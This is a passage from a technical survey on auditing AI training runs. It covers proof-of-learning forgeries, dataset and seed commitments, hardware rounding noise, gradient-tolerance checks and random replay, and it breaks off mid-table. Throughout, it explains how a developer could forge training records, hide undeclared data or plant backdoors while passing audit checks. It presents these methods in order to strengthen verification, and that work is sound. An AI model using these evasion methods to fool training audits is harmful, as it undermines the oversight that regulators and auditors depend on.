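Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently on real checkpoints, and prove that no other set of examples produces the same step when those conditions hold. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including those the earlier method had labeled forgeable. In a talk abstract, Baluta presents the test as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes over training data beyond reasonable doubt.

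The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues accept a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues accept none. Baluta and colleagues defend the stricter standard by showing that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. This growth would expose a forgery only if the auditor could rerun all of the training exactly, which hardware noise usually prevents.

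Suliman and colleagues asked whether the errors from forged batches are small enough to pass for rounding noise. They replayed honest records for four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and compared the errors with those from forged batches. The results depended a good deal on the number format. Float32 uses four bytes per number, while float16 and bfloat16 use two and round more coarsely, with bfloat16 the coarsest.

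| Number format | Largest honest error | Forged error, whole batch replaced | Forged error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | up to about 0.000001 | at least 10,000 times larger | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger (1 in 2,000) |
| float16 | 0.000004 to 0.00007 | at least 10,000 times larger | varied widely during training (1 in 100) |
| bfloat16 | 0.00007 to 0.0006 | about 100 times larger | similar to about 10 times larger (1 in 100) |

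So an auditor who has measured the honest error carefully would catch nearly all of these forgeries. The exceptions are steps where the developer replaces a single example that the model already handles well. Its gradient is small and hardly affects the average, so another easy example can take its place. Examples with a high loss, which are common early in training, are much harder to replace.

It's unclear how far this reassurance extends to frontier models. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 with very large batches, and both conditions favor the forger. In a run of many epochs, the developer has to replace an example every time it appears, including early on when its loss is high. A language model may see a document only once, so the developer would have just one step to forge. Suliman and colleagues tested only much smaller models, though, and suitable replacements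 might be harder to find for large ones.

They also looked at exact forgeries, which would pass even with a tolerance of zero. For fully connected networks (the simplest kind, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer), they prove that two different single examples never give the same gradient. Larger batches behave differently. If each example has $d$ input numbers, the batch has $b$ examples and the first layer has $d_1$ units, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

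$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

For images of 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 units, a batch of 115 images is enough. But the altered images may contain pixel values that no real image could have, and an auditor would reject those immediately. Nobody knows an efficient way to find altered batches made of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search is computationally infeasible. So a record that replays exactly on valid data is good evidence for the data claim, but not proof.

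### Why nobody has proved that replay is robust

A developer might also look for a different training path that ends at the same weights. Separate training runs are very unlikely to reach the same weights by accident. Fang and colleagues remeasured the reference distance between independently trained models and compared it with the size of the weights. Two ResNet-20 models were on average 71.5 apart, while the weights of one model have a norm (distance from zero) of about 55.5. The angle between the two sets of weights is therefore about 80 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected for unrelated directions. For ResNet-50, the distance was 58.1 and the norm was 44.6.

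Deliberate attempts to reach a known set of target weights from a fresh start also failed. Fang and colleagues tried every training example in turn, both at the start and after training the forger's model for 200 epochs to imitate the target. No example moved the model closer to the target. A batch averages the effects of its examples, so reordering the data would not have helped at those points. Synthetic images did no better, because moving the model closer to the target tended to conflict with the ordinary training objective. Tampering with the optimizer brought the weights closer, but they were still far from the target after as much computation as honest training takes.

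These experiments support the assumption that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training, but a proof would have to cover methods that nobody has tried. If the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, there would be one lowest point, and anyone who trained long enough would reach it. The loss of a deep network has many low points and many paths to each. It is an open question in non-convex optimization whether knowing one of these points reduces the computation needed to construct a valid path to it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove replay robust without a better understanding of how deep networks train. The other two assumptions also lead to open problems, namely how rounding noise behaves during training and which updates can represent the rest.

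Fang and colleagues prove that a forging method that used much less compute than honest training would have to produce records that honest training rarely produces. For instance, if the compute used in honest training varies by about 5 percent around its average, and a method always forges records using half that average, honest training would produce records like those at most 1 percent of the time. An auditor could in principle look for a bias toward such records, although a single record would reveal little about it.

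### Judging a record without its data

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues use "proof-of-training" for proof-of-learning and related schemes. They write that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in replay-based schemes. That seems a little harsh as a judgment of the scaled tolerance, though no one has proved that repair sufficient.

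The forgeries that matter can be sorted into two types. Data fabrication uses data that did not come from the claimed source or doesn't exist at all. Algorithm manipulation uses genuine data with a rigged training procedure, for example one that secretly contains the stolen model and pulls the weights toward it. If the auditor receives the procedure only as a program to run, replay will confirm that the program produces the recorded weights but won't reveal the rigging. An auditor of a frontier run would therefore need to read the training code as well as run it.

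Chang and colleagues also broke a 2023 scheme that avoids replay. Its auditor checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints without seeing the training data. With five epochs between checkpoints, a forged record matched the honest one on five of the properties. The sixth was the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, and the scheme treats a smaller value as a sign of an honest record. The forged record had the smaller value, 0.019 compared with 0.021 for the honest one.

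Their own scheme also works without the training data, but it tries to recover some of the information that the data left in the weights. The auditor builds a small set of synthetic images so that training on them with the declared procedure follows the recorded checkpoints as closely as possible. The auditor then trains new models on the synthetic images and measures their accuracy on real test images. If the checkpoints came from real training on real data, the synthetic images should contain some of the information from that data, and the new models should be more accurate than models trained on synthetic images built from a forged record.

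Chang and colleagues tested this with three image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing the honest record with seven forged ones in each case. With the largest synthetic sets, the honest record always scored highest, with 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. The margin tended to be wider for larger models and for CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. With smaller sets, a forged record sometimes scored highest. On CIFAR-10 with the simplest model and 100 synthetic images, the honest record's accuracy was only 0.54 times that of the best forgery.

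The scheme suits a court choosing between two people who both say they trained a model. It picks the best of several rival records but sets no threshold for accepting a single record, and an auditor of a frontier developer would normally have only one. It also doesn't use the declared data, so a developer who trained honestly on most of that data but slipped in one undeclared batch would probably score about as well as one who used only the declared data. Chang and colleagues leave language models to future work because most methods for constructing the synthetic data are for images and the computation would be heavy for such large models.

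## Fixing data, code and randomness before training

Several of the forgeries above depended on choices the forger made after learning which weights the record had to account for. A developer who must commit to the data, code and source of randomness before the first training step loses most of this freedom. Committing takes little computation, since it mostly involves hashing files, but it only helps if the hashes cover everything that affects the run.

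### Committing to the dataset

Suppose a dataset has eight documents, $d_1$ to $d_8$. The developer hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then hashes neighboring pairs, so that $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$, where $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The developer hashes the four results in pairs to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, then hashes those two together to get the Merkle root $r$. The developer publishes $r$ in a log that accepts new entries but lets no one change old ones.

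Suppose the auditor later asks whether document 6 was in the dataset. The developer sends the document and three hashes: $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The auditor then computes

$$h_6 = H(d_6), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \| h_6), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \| h_{78}), \quad r = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678})$$

and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had changed a single comma in document 6, the roots would not match. For a billion documents, the check takes 30 hashes instead of three. Showing that a document is absent is harder. The auditor would need the full list of hashes, and even then a copy of the document with one extra space would have a different hash.

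The developer also has to hash the right things. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) hashes each example's identifier, label and files together, so changing one label changes the root. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, also includes each item's position in the hash, which fixes the order of the list.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hash tree built from the documents, but its training ledger computes the root from the document IDs. Unless the IDs are hashes of the text, a developer could rewrite every document without changing the root. The tree also copies the last hash whenever a level has an odd number of hashes, so a dataset of three documents has the same root as one that lists the third document twice. Numbering the documents, as Su and colleagues do, would give these two datasets different roots.

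Language models train on tokens (short pieces of text) that the developer produces by filtering, splitting and encoding the documents. The commitment must therefore include the preprocessing code, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties a hash of that code to the dataset root. A developer who commits separately to the raw and the processed data also has to show that the two match. An auditor with access to the data could check this by rerunning the preprocessing on a random sample of documents. A similar problem arises in the master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), whose protocol uses two kinds of commitment to the same records and assumes that they agree.

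### Committing to the code, settings and starting weights

Su and colleagues give a fairly complete list of what else to fix: the starting model, optimizer, loss, batch size, preprocessing, learning-rate schedule, number format, random seeds, number of steps and stopping rule. Without a stopping rule, the developer could keep training and release whichever checkpoint suited them. Liu and Sharma also hash the starting optimizer state.

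The developer doesn't have to publish any of this in readable form. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) combine a hash of the training specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting weights, and publish one hash of all three. The architecture stays private until the developer has to open the commitment or prove something about it.

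Randomness needs more care than a line in the settings file that gives the seed as 42. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, list where training uses random numbers and what an attacker could gain by controlling them:

| Where training uses random numbers | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Splitting the data into training and test sets | Leave out chosen examples or classes |
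| Ordering examples and batches | Slow training, lower accuracy or plant a backdoor |
| Altering training images (random crops, colors, blur) | Plant a backdoor while preserving overall accuracy |
| Drawing the starting weights | Lower accuracy or lengthen training |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Make the model neglect certain classes |

Prabhu and colleagues consider an outside attacker who exploits or compromises a software library, whereas a developer under audit already controls the libraries it uses. They also found that random number generators differ between software frameworks, and between types of hardware within one framework. The same seed can therefore give different numbers, so the developer has to commit to the generator and its version too.

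### Deriving the seed from the data

A developer who commits to a seed may still have chosen it for a reason. Choi and colleagues remove most of that choice by computing the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\left(H(d_1) \| H(d_2) \| \cdots \| H(d_a) \| s_{\text{rand}}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of documents and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so they can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The auditor can recompute both from the document hashes.

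In the example with eight documents, suppose the seed gives the order 3, 8, 1, 6, 5, 2, 7, 4. The developer sets aside the last two documents, 7 and 4, as a validation set and trains on the batches (3, 8), (1, 6) and (5, 2). If the developer corrects a comma in document 6, the seed changes completely. This changes the starting weights, and the new order might be 5, 1, 7, 4, 2, 8, 6, 3.

Now suppose the developer wants to write document 6 so that the second training step pushes the weights in a particular direction. They need to know the weights just before that step, which depend on the starting weights and the first batch. Both depend on the seed, and the seed depends on document 6, so every edit to the document changes the weights the developer was designing it for.

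The developer can't choose convenient starting weights directly, and can only try seeds and see what weights they produce. This makes it much harder to plant the backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues, which requires tampering with the random numbers for the first layer. But Choi and colleagues let the developer's settings define how the random number generator's output becomes weights, so the auditor has to read that code.

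The derived seed also makes it harder to hide the use of a document by replacing its batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lists adversary-controlled sampling as one of two published ways to find a replacement batch with nearly the same gradient. If the developer drops one person's document from the declared dataset, the seed and every batch change, so the genuine checkpoints no longer fit the declared order.

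A model's loss tends to fall most on the documents it has just seen, and Choi and colleagues use this to check that the developer followed the order. The auditor samples documents that the seed assigns to one segment and counts how many had a larger fall in loss over that segment than the median training document. If the order is false, the count should be about half the sample. A count of 65 or more out of 100 would happen by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time. The test can show which segment a document belongs to, but only replay can check its place within the segment.

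### How much choice the developer keeps

The 32-bit number gives the developer about 4.3 billion seeds to try. Eight documents have only 40,320 possible orders, so in the small example the developer could find a seed for any order they wanted. A real dataset has far too many orders for that, but trying many seeds may still give the developer a smaller advantage.

Auditors use the validation set as a baseline for what the model has not seen. Choi and colleagues fill it with the last documents in the seeded order to keep the developer from picking them. If the set holds 1 percent of the documents, about one seed in 100 million will put four particular documents in it. Around 43 of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds would do this, so a developer who searched them all could choose about four validation documents, which is harmless in a set of thousands. However, the 32-bit limit is not firm,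 because adding a space to any document before committing gives the developer another 4.3 billion seeds to try.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Nobody knows this value in advance, so a model prepared earlier will not match it. It is probably best to combine the two methods by having the developer publish the dataset root, wait for the next public random value, and hash both into the seed. The developer then can't search for a seed before committing, and the auditor learns that a run with this seed began after the random value was published, which a seed derived only from the data can't show.

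The developer could still register a run and, if they did not like the random draw, register another. Liu and Sharma allow one attempt per registration number and count an abandoned run as a failed attempt.

### The unproved part of the argument

Choi and colleagues assume that the hash function behaves like a truly random function, though they acknowledge that no real function does. This assumption is common in cryptography and is probably less of a problem than their claim that a developer cannot find a second seed from which honest training would lead to the same final weights.

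The argument that trying random seeds won't make training end near chosen target weights is informal and relies on symmetry. If a network has a hidden layer of 100 units, rearranging the units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's behavior. There are $100!$ such arrangements, more than $10^{157}$. Training doesn't favor any of them, so with a random start and a fixed sequence of data, a run is as likely to end near one arrangement of the target weights as near any other. If $k$ of these arrangements are more than $2r$ apart from each other, a run can end within distance $r$ of only one of them. The chance that it ends that close to the target is therefore at most $1/k$, which makes trying seeds hopeless when $k$ is enormous.

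The argument depends on the arrangements being far apart, an assumption Choi and colleagues call "sometimes-invalid". In their example, a network trained on data whose labels are all zero ends with weights of zero from every start, so all arrangements coincide. The assumption also fails for models with a single linear layer, because every start leads to nearly the same weights. To check it for a particular model, an auditor could rearrange the final weights and measure the distances. The argument also holds the data fixed, so it does not rule out a search over datasets and seeds together.

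Even a proof would support only the claim about the data. A developer can declare one dataset, follow its seed exactly and also train on undeclared batches between the declared ones. Fixing the seed does not prevent this, and Choi and colleagues treat it as a separate attack.

### When the plan changes

Training procedures are rarely final before someone has tried them. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, therefore let a scientist experiment freely and post a full specification, which they call a blueprint, only before a run that they want checked. If the run fails, the scientist posts a new blueprint, and the ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict. (They tested the checks on models of up to 500,000 weights but did not implement the ledger commitments.)

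SciCheck does not verify how the scientist chose the blueprint. A developer could privately train models with different data and settings until one came out as they wanted, and only then register the blueprint that produced it. Deriving the seed from a public value released after registration would at least prevent them from testing the exact run in advance.

Some changes need no amendment if the developer commits to a rule instead of a fixed order. Choi and colleagues note that the generator can follow a randomized curriculum, for example web text first and then a mixture with more code, with a random order inside each phase. The rule could also say when to change the mixture, such as when the validation loss on code stops falling. To allow for unforeseen changes, the developer could commit to more documents than the run needs. A later change would then alter only how often the model sees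 each kind of document, and nobody could write new documents to suit the current weights.

Otherwise the developer has to amend the commitment. A reasonable amendment would contain a hash of the current checkpoint, the old and new dataset roots, the changed settings and the step at which they take effect. The developer would post it before training continued, and the old entry would stay in the log. Choi and colleagues' method for data that arrives in stages fits this well because it gives each new dataset its own seed and continues training in the new order.

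But a developer who amends the data during training knows the current weights when choosing the new data, which the original seed was meant to prevent. They can write documents for the current checkpoint, and if those documents all push the weights in roughly the same direction, shuffling them makes little difference. They could also wait for a convenient checkpoint before amending. An auditor should probably examine amended data more closely than the original data, and replay the first training segments after every amendment.

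Hardware faults cause a similar problem. After a crash, the developer reloads a checkpoint and continues, and an auditor can't easily distinguish a real fault from an excuse to discard a stretch of training. Counting every interruption as a failed attempt would be impractical for a long run on thousands of chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a faithful restart needs the states of the optimizer, the data loader and every random component, the details of numerical precision, and a seed schedule that the developer committed to earlier. With these, the restarted run has to repeat the same batches with the same random numbers, so the developer gains nothing by crashing the run. Skipping a batch that made the loss jump would require an amendment.

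Reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored outputs, is the hardest case because the data does not exist before training. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not cover it, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet extended theirs to it. The developer can still commit in advance to the prompts, the scoring code and the seeds for generating outputs, and then commit to each group of outputs before training on it. Deriving a new seed from each group adds little if the group is a single batch, since the order of examples within a batch does not affect their average gradient. The auditor would have to regenerate some outputs from the recorded weights to check that they are genuine.

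### What a ledger can establish

Xu and colleagues' training ledger shows how far hashes alone can go. Each entry records the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, the model's validation results and a commitment to the new weights. The entries form a chain:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \| \text{entry}_t)$$

Changing any entry changes every later hash. The auditor recomputes the dataset root and the hash chain, compares the first and last weights with the declared ones, and checks that the recorded results are consistent. Xu and colleagues state that these checks establish the integrity of the record but do not verify that the training happened as described.

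In the example of the model with a single weight, the altered record had checkpoints of 4, 8, 7 and 4.5, and an undeclared example had gone into the second. A hash chain over those four entries would pass every integrity check, because nobody changed them after posting. A developer who had done no training at all could also invent the entries and hash them in seconds. Having to post them one at a time during the supposed run would only force the developer to invent them on schedule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the term "phantom computations" for commitments that agree with each other but describe work that nobody did.

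A ledger can also describe a real run that produced a different model from the one submitted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol allows this because it does not yet require the committed segments to form one continuous run. Su and colleagues prevent it by committing to a single list of checkpoints, where each segment ends at the checkpoint that starts the next. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the developer hands over.

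The same limit applies to the dataset root. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. The check protects an honest developer whose files someone else has altered, but a dishonest developer can remove it, or run it and then load different files.

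## Telling rounding differences from tampering

Because of hardware noise, even an honest segment rarely replays exactly. The auditor can either require training that repeats bit for bit, so that any mismatch is suspicious, or measure how much honest replays vary and tolerate that much.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. The float16 format has so few that, near its maximum of 65,504, it can represent only multiples of 32. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If it adds the first two numbers first, they cancel, and the total is 1. If it adds the last two first, it must round the exact sum, −65,503, to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

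Training consists largely of long sums, and several things can change the order in which the terms are added. One is the kernel, the program that carries out an operation on a graphics chip. It divides a sum among many small processors, and the fastest kernels let each processor add its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same gradient computation ten times with such a kernel. The largest difference between runs averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention, and was zero when the order was fixed.

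Rounding differences also depend on the type of chip. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's Ampere chips add the running total to eight products, then add the next eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit, so the two generations can produce different results even when they run the same software.

In a large run, gradients also have to be added up across many chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run designed for auditing, explains that in NVIDIA's standard communication library, the order of addition depends on the number of chips and how they are connected. Adding the same pieces on a single chip matched the multi-chip result to about one part in 100 billion, but not exactly. An auditor with a smaller cluster therefore can't reproduce the developer's results bit for bit unless the developer changes how the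 chips communicate.

### Copying the developer's rounding

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method meant to let the auditor use a different type of chip from the trainer. The trainer and auditor both compute with more digits than the model needs (64 bits per number for a 32-bit model) and round to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between chips start in the last digits of the longer format, so rounding usually removes them.

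Rounding can fail to make the developer's and auditor's results match when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two representable numbers. For example, if the representable numbers are the whole numbers, and the developer's chip computes 2.4998 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the developer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. The developer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions. In this case the developer records "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 2.

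But the auditor can't copy every rounding direction. If the developer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both should round to 3, but copying the developer's direction and rounding down would give the auditor 2. The developer therefore logs a direction only when the value is further than some threshold from its rounded result, and otherwise writes "ignore". With a threshold of 0.3, the developer would log the direction for 2.4998 and write "ignore" for 3.0001.

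The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for both an image classifier with 23 million weights and a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model with 117 million. The auditor had to override its own rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step. Srivastava and colleagues report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

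Storage is a bigger problem, because the developer can't predict which entries the auditor will need and has to keep them all. The compressed log for GPT-2 took at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a trillion-token run would need about 35 petabytes, even for this small model. Frontier developers also train in formats of 16 bits or fewer because their chips are fastest in those formats, and computing at higher precision would lose much of that speed.

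Once honest results match exactly, disputes are easy to settle. The developer and the auditor each hash their weights at every checkpoint and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots differ, they work down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find a checkpoint where they agree followed by one where they don't. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then reruns only the training between those two checkpoints. A developer who doesn't reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

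This procedure also protects an honest developer from a false accusation. However, the auditor has to rerun all of the training to build the tree, and at least one auditor who does so must be honest.

The log gives a dishonest developer some freedom. Srivastava and colleagues consider a developer who knows which chip the auditor uses and chooses the rounding direction wherever a value is close to halfway. With $n$ such values, there are $2^n$ possible models. They argue that the developer can't use this to plant a backdoor of their choice, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. That seems reasonable, especially since the developer would have to train each candidate to find out how it behaves.

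A simpler weakness of the correction rule is that it does not check whether the auditor's value is close to halfway. If both chips compute 2.9 and the log records "down", the auditor rounds to 2 instead of 3. The auditor should reject any log entry that overrides a value far from halfway.

Badash and colleagues try to avoid using a log. They worked out how the matrix units of several NVIDIA chips add and round, and wrote software that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips exactly on all 100,000 random matrix products in their test. The developer has to say which chip they used but doesn't have to change the training. So far the software covers only matrix products, whereas replaying a language model's training also requires reproducing attention and communication between chips.

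### What exact repetition costs

An auditor who has the same type of chip as the developer doesn't need a log or a simulator. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that running a trained model gives identical results when the chip type, software, number format and way of splitting each layer across chips stay the same. To get identical results in training, the kernels and communication software must also add numbers in a fixed order.

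Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on eight NVIDIA H100 chips training a Llama model with 7 billion weights:

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary training step | Repeatable training step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix products accounted for about 0.8 percent and communication for almost nothing. Most of the rest came from attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the sequence. Attention takes more computation as sequences get longer, so the slowdown could be larger for models trained on much longer sequences.

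The difficulty is in computing the gradients for attention. The chip divides the sequence into blocks, and each processor takes one block of "keys" and contributes to the gradients of many blocks of "queries". In the repeatable mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, the processors must add their contributions in a fixed order, which leaves many of them idle. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduces the speed of the gradient computation by up to 37.9 percent.

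Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by starting each processor on a different block. With three processors and three query blocks, processor 1 takes the blocks in the order 1, 2, 3, processor 2 in the order 2, 3, 1, and processor 3 in the order 3, 1, 2. No two processors need the same block at once, and block 1 always receives contributions from the processors in the order 1, 3, 2. In most language models each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives some processors much less work than others, so they pair long tasks with short ones.

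The new schedules made the repeatable gradient computation for attention up to 1.28 times as fast. They sped up a whole block of a language model, attention and everything else included, by 2 to 10 percent. Even if the largest gain applied to the worst case, the gradient computation would still be about 20 percent slower than in ordinary training.

Some developers already accept this slowdown for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training kernels whose results repeat exactly from end to end "with minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure. DeepSeek wanted repeatable training mainly to find bugs and to trace the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. In its attention kernel, each processor adds into a separate buffer, and a later step sums the buffers in a fixed order.

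Tensor parallelism is harder to make repeatable because it splits the matrices within each layer across several chips, which then have to add their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NVIDIA's fast method for adding these results did not repeat exactly for messages above 128 megabytes, and that the settings that did repeat reduced bandwidth by 64 or 89 percent. They estimate that the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step. They suggest the real effect may be small, because chips can compute while they communicate, but they have not measured it in a full run.

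Their near-zero overhead for other communication also calls for some caution. It relies on additions done inside NVIDIA's network switches, and *Purlin* (2026), which describes alternative communication software, warns that the order of these additions appears to be unspecified. The results may have matched in every test without any guarantee that they will match on another cluster.

The order of additions can be fixed. In *OPEN-1B*, the chips first exchange their pieces without adding them, and each chip then sums what it received in a set order. A single chip can later reproduce the same sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) uses one fixed tree of additions, so the result stays the same however many chips share a layer. The paper reports substantial overhead. *CertiSum* (2026) presents bit-identical training across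 hardware platforms and ways of splitting the model, using a 4-bit number format. Exact repetition with tensor parallelism therefore looks possible, but its overhead in a frontier run is still uncertain.

### Measuring how much honest replays vary

If the developer did not train repeatably, the auditor has to set a tolerance. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate one for each operation and narrows any dispute to one of them. Su and colleagues' OVIG protocol applies a tolerance to whole segments. It is for clients who outsource post-training (further training of an existing model). The client publishes the data and settings, a provider acts as the developer and does the training, and a committee of auditors replays random segments on whatever chips it has.

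Instead of comparing the replayed and recorded weights directly, the auditor computes the gradient of the loss at both sets of weights, using the same batch, and compares the gradients. If the weights differ by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$\nabla L(W + \delta) - \nabla L(W) \approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Moving either weight by 0.001 gives the same distance between the old and new weights. But it changes the gradient by 0.1 for the sharply curved weight and by only 0.00001 for the other. The check is therefore most sensitive to tampering in directions where the loss on the declared data curves sharply.

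OVIG's auditor also checks the errors at 23 percentiles instead of relying on a single distance, which can hide the difference between rounding and tampering. Suppose a gradient has four numbers, and honest rounding produces errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4 while tampering produces errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2. The Euclidean distance is 4 in both cases, but the median error is 0 for the honest replay and 2 for the altered one. The auditor checks each percentile both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient, and rejects the segment if any error exceeds its limit.

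Su and colleagues derived the limits from honest runs on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Every type of chip replays the same short stretch of honest training. For each number in the gradient, the client (or someone they appoint) records the largest error on any chip. The limits are the percentiles of these largest errors, multiplied by three for safety. Honest errors are usually largest early in training, so a short run from the beginning gives fairly generous limits for the rest.

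In the tests, the auditor caught every attack on the segments it checked. Four attacks were shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the inputs. With a checkpoint at every step, these shortcuts typically produced errors about 700 to 2 million times the limit.

In another test, the provider knew OVIG's limits and pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as those limits allowed. Without a check, this changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions by Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Under OVIG's limits, it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. With the same interval, a tolerance on the distance between weights allowed all 100 to change.

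The limits rarely rejected honest segments. When the model, data and settings stayed the same, they rejected fewer than 0.5 percent, even without the safety factor. The highest rate, 1.1 percent per segment, came from using limits measured on one dataset to check training on another. At that rate, if an auditor checked 25 segments and the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at least one check about 24 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore measure the limits again whenever the data changes substantially.

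Su and colleagues put the added computation at 14.3 percent when five auditors each replay 5 percent of a million-step run with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Together the auditors repeat 25 percent of the steps, so the figure implies that replaying a step took only a little more than half as long as running it during training. Auditors of other runs should probably plan for the full 25 percent.

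Saving every 2,000th step instead of every step reduced storage 1,996-fold, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes, and the check still caught the attacks over these longer segments. The job trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with an optimizer that has no internal state. Saving all 4 billion weights would take about 160 times as much storage.

### What the gradient check misses

OVIG is designed for clients who outsource training, and it suits them much better than it would suit an audit of a frontier developer. The client writes the instructions and has every reason to set the limits honestly. In a frontier audit, the developer writes the instructions, and few others may have the hardware to measure honest variation at that scale. The committee decides by majority vote, so a developer who controlled three of five auditors could pass any record. The provider also loses a deposit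 if caught cheating, which should deter a company trying to save money but might not deter a government hiding what went into a military model.

The check detects only changes that noticeably affect the gradient on the declared data. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the developer can move the weights that way without changing the gradient much. A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary behavior could be such a change. The strongest attack that Su and colleagues tested changed the model's answers to particular ordinary inputs, so its failure is only weak evidence that a backdoor with a hidden trigger would also fail.

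OVIG also leaves deliberate attacks on the optimizer state out of scope, though it requires the replayed and recorded states to be consistent. A developer could alter the optimizer state without changing the gradient at the checkpoint, and the next replay would start from the altered state and reproduce its effects.

### Why a skeptical auditor should want exact repetition

When training repeats exactly, the auditor can compare hashes and needs no tolerance. This stops forgeries like the records of tiny updates that passed under a fixed tolerance. An undeclared update within a replayed segment changes the hash even if it hardly affects the gradient, and the hash can cover the optimizer state too. A false list of data could pass only as an exact forgery, which Suliman and colleagues conjecture is infeasible to find with valid examples. Anyone with the right chips, software and data can repeat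 the check, so a single honest auditor can expose a false record whatever a committee decides. Cryptographic proofs about the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually perform also require exact repetition.

For a high-stakes audit, slowing training by several percent to make it repeatable seems reasonable. But the developer has to plan for this before training, because nobody can make a finished run repeatable. The developer also has to preserve the exact software, and the auditor needs access to the same type of chip.

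Exact comparison can still reject an honest record if a faulty chip makes an undetected arithmetic mistake, since one wrong bit changes the hash. If two independent replays agree with each other but not with the record, the auditor knows that something went wrong in the original run, but not whether it was deliberate. Developers could reduce this problem by replaying some of their own segments during training and correcting any errors before they commit to the weights.

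If one operation cannot be repeated exactly, the developer can save its results during training. The auditor then checks that the saved results match its own within a narrow tolerance and continues the replay from the saved values, so that the rest of the segment still has to match exactly.

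## Choosing which parts to check

An auditor who can replay only 1 percent of a training run has to choose which 1 percent. Replaying the largest updates first failed because forgers could plan around the rule. The obvious alternative is to choose at random.

### The odds of random replay

Suppose the auditor replays each training step with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the developer has tampered with $m$ steps. Each of these escapes replay with probability $1-p$, so they all escape with probability $(1-p)^m$. The auditor therefore replays at least one of them with probability

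$$1-(1-p)^m$$

| Altered steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Replaying 5% | Replaying 25% | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% | 95% |
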